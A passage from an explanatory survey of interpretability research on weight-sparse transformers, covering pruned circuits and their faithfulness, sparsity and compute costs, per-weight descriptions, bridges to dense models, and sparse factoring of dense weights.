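A circuit for counting brackets is larger, with 283 edges attached to its six main channels and another 1,217 in parts the researchers left out of their diagram. The circuit determines whether the model closes one list or two. An attention head averages a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far, and the model uses a high average to identify a nested list.

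This mechanism should fail on long lists. Two open brackets in 20 tokens give an average of 0.10, and one gives 0.05. But two in 100 tokens give only 0.02, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The unpruned model did make this mistake, and its errors varied with the strength of the signal. An extra bracket in a code comment also caused the model to close two lists instead of one.

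These predictions are stronger evidence than a low task loss, because pruning did not select the circuit for predicting mistakes. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, so they may average over the context too.

### Sparsity, size and cost

OpenAI's researchers plot capability, measured by pretraining loss, against interpretability, measured by the average size of a pruned circuit. Making a model sparser shrinks its circuits but raises its loss. Making the model larger while holding the number of nonzero weights constant improves this trade-off. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a larger sparse model can have smaller circuits at the same performance, or perform better with equally readable circuits.

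For example, a matrix that connects 1,000 inputs to 1,000 neurons with 10,000 nonzero weights has an average of ten connections per neuron. If the numbers of inputs and neurons both double but the number of nonzero weights stays the same, the average falls to five. The computation is spread over more neurons, so each one can have a narrower role.

The researchers acknowledge that circuit size is only a rough measure of interpretability. In their more complex circuits, some concepts are still spread over several nodes that also have other functions. Keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights also remains difficult.

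Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Graphics processors get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and a sparse model's scattered nonzero weights don't fit into such blocks. On Nvidia's H100, the circuits for block multiplication can do about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the chip's other circuits. The researchers expect better software to help but think these models are unlikely ever to approach the efficiency of dense ones. They conclude that training an interpretable frontier model this way is infeasible.

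Limiting active neurons instead of weights may cost less. The children's-story model of Korznikov and colleagues, mentioned earlier, has ordinary dense weights but only eight active neurons per feedforward block. Its neurons scored 0.866 for automated interpretability, compared with 0.605 for a dense model with the same loss, where guessing scores 0.5. Matching that loss took eight times as many neurons. Across 35 small models, Korznikov and colleagues fitted

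loss = 1.696 × M^−0.038 × K^−0.015,

where M is the relative width of the feedforward blocks and K the number of active neurons. By this formula, cutting K from 64 to 8 requires about 2.3 times the width to keep the loss constant. The models have only five layers, so the formula may not hold at larger sizes. It also doesn't describe the cost of sparse weights.

### Circuits that the model may not use

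In a 2026 replication, a researcher trained sparse and dense models on simple stories and pruned them for three tasks. On two tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense models at a given loss, as OpenAI had found. On the third, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits. Many of the circuits looked easy to interpret, and the researcher then tested whether they described what the full model was doing.

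The first test used a task that the model had no reason to have learned, as a control for pruning similar to the random labels used as a control for probes. After a prompt such as "when Leo fell," the correct continuation was "is" if the name was male and "when" if it was female. A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with more than 95 per cent accuracy. The sensible version, choosing between "he" and "she", needed about ten nodes, which is some reassurance that pruning finds real structure more easily. But the result also means that an interpretable circuit of 30 nodes could be an accident of the search.

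Parts of the circuits also worked differently inside the full model. In one pronoun circuit, an attention head spread its attention evenly over the prompt and picked out the name only because the kept value channels were almost inactive on other words. In the full model, the same head attended strongly to the name. In another circuit, a node identified questions, but its activation in the full model didn't depend on whether the sentence was a question.

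The most direct test used prompts such as "when Mia was at the store, Kim urged", where the answer is the pronoun for the first person. All the prompts used for pruning named one man and one woman. Two rules fit them equally well:

- use the pronoun for the first name,
- use the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name.

On a prompt with two women, the first rule gives "her" and the second gives "him". The full model chose the right pronoun 81 per cent of the time when both people had the same gender, so it could not have been relying on the second rule alone. The researcher pruned this model 100 times with different random seeds, and 77 of the runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the correct pronoun almost no probability on same-gender prompts, because pruning had kept only the second rule.

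Some of this may come from a rescaling step at the end of a transformer, which divides each activation by its size. Suppose a node writes 1 in the direction of the right answer, and the full activation has size 10. After rescaling, the node contributes 0.1. If pruning removes nearly everything else, the size falls to about 1 and the same node contributes about 1. A small circuit can therefore appear to perform a task that requires many nodes in the full model. When the researcher kept the full model's scaling factors, the circuits became much larger. They did better on same-gender prompts in a larger model but worse in a smaller one, so this correction doesn't solve the problem.

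The researcher concludes that the pruning method is at fault and that the results are weak evidence about whether sparse training is a good idea. The tests apply more directly to the replication than to OpenAI's circuits, because the replication set removed nodes to zero, which usually gave smaller circuits, while OpenAI set them to their averages. In hindsight, the researcher thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits, although the pronoun task would then have needed about 100 nodes. OpenAI's researchers accept that averaging is an imperfect test.

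### Deleting nodes in different combinations

In one reply to the replication, a researcher who works on parameter decomposition, which splits a model's weights into simple parts, argued that removing everything outside a circuit at once lets errors cancel. For example, if one node outside the circuit adds 4 to the margin for the right answer and another subtracts 4, deleting both leaves the margin unchanged, so neither seems to matter. But deleting only the first lowers the margin by 4. A search over thousands of nodes can find many combinations that cancel in this way.

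The proposed remedy is to delete random subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, or to let an adversary choose the most damaging subset. If the answer doesn't change, those nodes are unlikely to be important. An adversary that can choose a new subset for every prompt might break even a faithful circuit by exploiting noise, so the reply suggests making it choose one subset for a whole batch of prompts.

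Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, apply the idea to a dense language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts,

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … ,

where each part reads the activation along one direction v and writes along another direction u. For each input, their method learns which parts are necessary. It then requires the model to give nearly the same output whenever those parts are present, whatever combination of the others an adversary removes or weakens. Bushnaq and colleagues report that this gave a better balance between sparsity and accuracy than transcoders did, and that the parts were about as interpretable.

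Such a test would have exposed the two cancelling nodes. It might have missed the wrong pronoun rule if every prompt still named one man and one woman, because both rules give the same answers on those prompts. A circuit therefore also needs to be checked on prompts unlike those used to find it. The replication also proposes checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits when the pruning method is more faithful.

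### What a single weight is for

The problems with pruning arise from choosing a task and then searching for a circuit. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoid the search by asking when a single weight matters across ordinary training text. They sample nonzero weights from the feedforward blocks and treat each one as follows:

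1. Set the weight to zero and find the tokens at which the model's predictions change most.
2. Show these tokens and their surroundings to a language model, which writes up to 100 short Python functions describing when the weight matters.
3. Set the weight to zero everywhere except where a function says that it matters, and measure how much of the lost performance returns.
4. Repeat step 3 with the function reversed, and keep the best function.

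If L₀ is the normal loss, L₁ the loss without the weight and L_f the loss when the weight is restored where the function f applies, the first measure is

recovery = 1 − (L_f − L₀)/(L₁ − L₀).

The second, called inverse, is the same quantity for the places where f does not apply. A good description has a recovery near 1 and an inverse near 0. Its score is the smaller of the recovery and 1 minus the inverse. Suppose the loss is normally 2.300 and rises to 2.310 without the weight. If restoring the weight only where f applies lowers the loss to 2.301, the recovery is 0.9. If restoring it only elsewhere lowers the loss to 2.309, the inverse is 0.1, and the score is 0.9. A weight passes if its description scores at least 0.75 and f applies to no more than half of the text.

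The table gives the percentage of weights that passed. The last column counts a weight only if its average score over ten more text samples was reliably high.

| Model | Text used to write the description | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse code model | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse model from the replication | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense model from the replication | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
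| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The advantage of sparse models grows as the test becomes stricter, which suggests that many descriptions of dense weights fit only the text they came from. The conference listing for the study, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives ranges of 17 to 35 per cent for sparse models and 5 to 9 per cent for dense ones, which match the figures for the single new sample. The abstract of the July 2026 paper gives 12 to 31 per cent for sparse models, which doesn't match any column. The figures for ten samples are the safest to use, and by that measure at least 85 per cent of the nonzero weights in the sparse models have no reliable short description.

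Some descriptions are very precise. One weight in the code model matters only at the words "import" and "from". A neuron that responds to numbers has nine nonzero input weights, each described separately, and the descriptions include one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. A weight in the string-closing circuit scored −0.98 when its description could refer only to the current token, because that token alone doesn't show whether a quotation mark opens or closes a string. It scored 0.83 when the description could also refer to tokens up to eight positions earlier.

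The rates are low partly because the descriptions are short Python functions, which can't easily express meaning or grammar. The choice of language model also changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points, though not the order of the four models. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim add that a description covers when a weight matters, not what it computes. The weights that mattered most were easier to describe, and dense models had few such weights in the sample. Some of the gap may therefore arise because dense models spread their computation over more weights, which makes each weight's effect small and hard to measure.

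### Bridges between a sparse model and a dense one

All the circuits described so far belong to models that researchers trained to be sparse. To explain an existing dense model, OpenAI's researchers trained a new sparse model alongside it and connected the two with small translators called bridges. The sparse model is a surrogate, but it has to match the dense model's activations throughout the network as well as its outputs. The training works like this:

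1. Keep the dense model's weights fixed and create a sparse model with the same number of layers.
2. Before and after every attention or feedforward block, add an encoder that translates the dense model's activation into the sparse model's, and a decoder that translates in the other direction.
3. Run both models on the same text and penalise the errors of every encoder and decoder.
4. Run the text through the first part of the dense model, translate the activation and finish in the sparse model. Penalise any difference from the dense model's own predictions.
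5. Do the same in reverse, starting in the sparse model and finishing in the dense one.

The sparse model also learns to predict the next token as usual. If d and s are the dense and sparse activations at point i, f is the encoder and g the decoder, the penalty in step 3 is

Σ [error(f(dᵢ), sᵢ) + error(g(sᵢ), dᵢ)],

where each error is the squared difference relative to the size of the target. A small error here is not enough, because the missing part might be exactly what the later layers need. The mixed runs in steps 4 and 5 penalise such losses directly. A four-layer model has eight blocks, so there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to choose a model for each block. Training uses only those with a single switch from one model to the other.

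### Carrying an edit across

The researchers used bridges to test whether a node in a sparse circuit corresponds to something in the dense model. In the first experiment, both models had four layers and the task was to close a string. The sparse circuit had a channel for the type of quotation mark. The researchers gave the models a string with a double quote and calculated how much this channel would change if the quote were single. They then translated the change into the dense model's activations:

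x′ = x + α(c_single − c_double)r.

Here x is the dense activation, c is the value of the sparse channel, r is the direction the decoder assigns to that channel, and α, which ranges from 0 to 1, sets the strength of the edit. The edit steeply increased the dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote.

The second experiment used lines of code ending in "True". A line that begins with "while" needs a colon next, and one that begins with "return" needs a new line. A sparse channel was strongly negative throughout lines that began with "while", "if" or "except". The researchers gave the models a "return" line and carried over the channel's value for a "while" line. This made the dense model more likely to predict a colon, but the effect was weaker than in the first experiment.

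Both results show that a channel chosen for its role in the sparse model corresponds to a direction that influences the dense model in the expected way. They don't show that the dense model uses the same steps to compute the type of quote. It might use several neurons instead of one detector and one classifier, and the edit would still work if it changed their combined result. The training objective also favors correct predictions by the dense model from translated activations, so some success is to be expected. But training didn't guarantee that a single channel's share of the translation would be enough, so that part of the result is more informative.

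Editing an earlier step would test the mechanism more fully. If the dense model finds the opening quote in the same way, weakening the quote detector's signal and carrying that change over to the dense model should make it attend less to that token. The researchers call their bridge experiments preliminary and suggest that a sparse model trained only on text about a narrow subject, such as deception or refusals, could be practical for larger dense models.

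### Factoring the dense model's own weights

A cheaper alternative begins with the dense model's weights instead of a new model. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replace each weight matrix W with a product of two sparse matrices,

W ≈ AB.

Each unit between A and B reads a few inputs and writes to a few outputs, and a researcher can keep or remove it like a node in a sparse model. Replacing all 48 attention and feedforward matrices in GPT-2 small raised the loss to 3.90 because small errors accumulated. Further training of the nonzero values lowered it to 3.44. A weight-sparse model trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights, 26.8 million, had a loss of 3.45 but needed 2.9 billion tokens of text, compared with 21 million for the factored model.

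Yan and colleagues then looked for circuits on four tasks. On two of them, the weight-sparse model's circuits failed a basic test, because deleting them hardly hurt performance or even improved it. The factored model's circuits passed on all four. However, this is a poor test of OpenAI's method, because about 32 per cent of the weights in this sparse model were nonzero, compared with about 0.1 per cent in OpenAI's sparsest models. Yan and colleagues also chose nodes by attribution scores, which OpenAI's researchers had found much worse than trained pruning at finding small circuits.

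The factored model may also be unfaithful to GPT-2, because its further training rewards it for predicting text and not for matching GPT-2's activations. Its new values may therefore no longer describe how GPT-2 computes its predictions. Replacing a single matrix avoids the further training, and Yan and colleagues did this in models as large as Qwen3.5-27B. In those tests, their circuits needed fewer connections than transcoder circuits to preserve the same behaviour.
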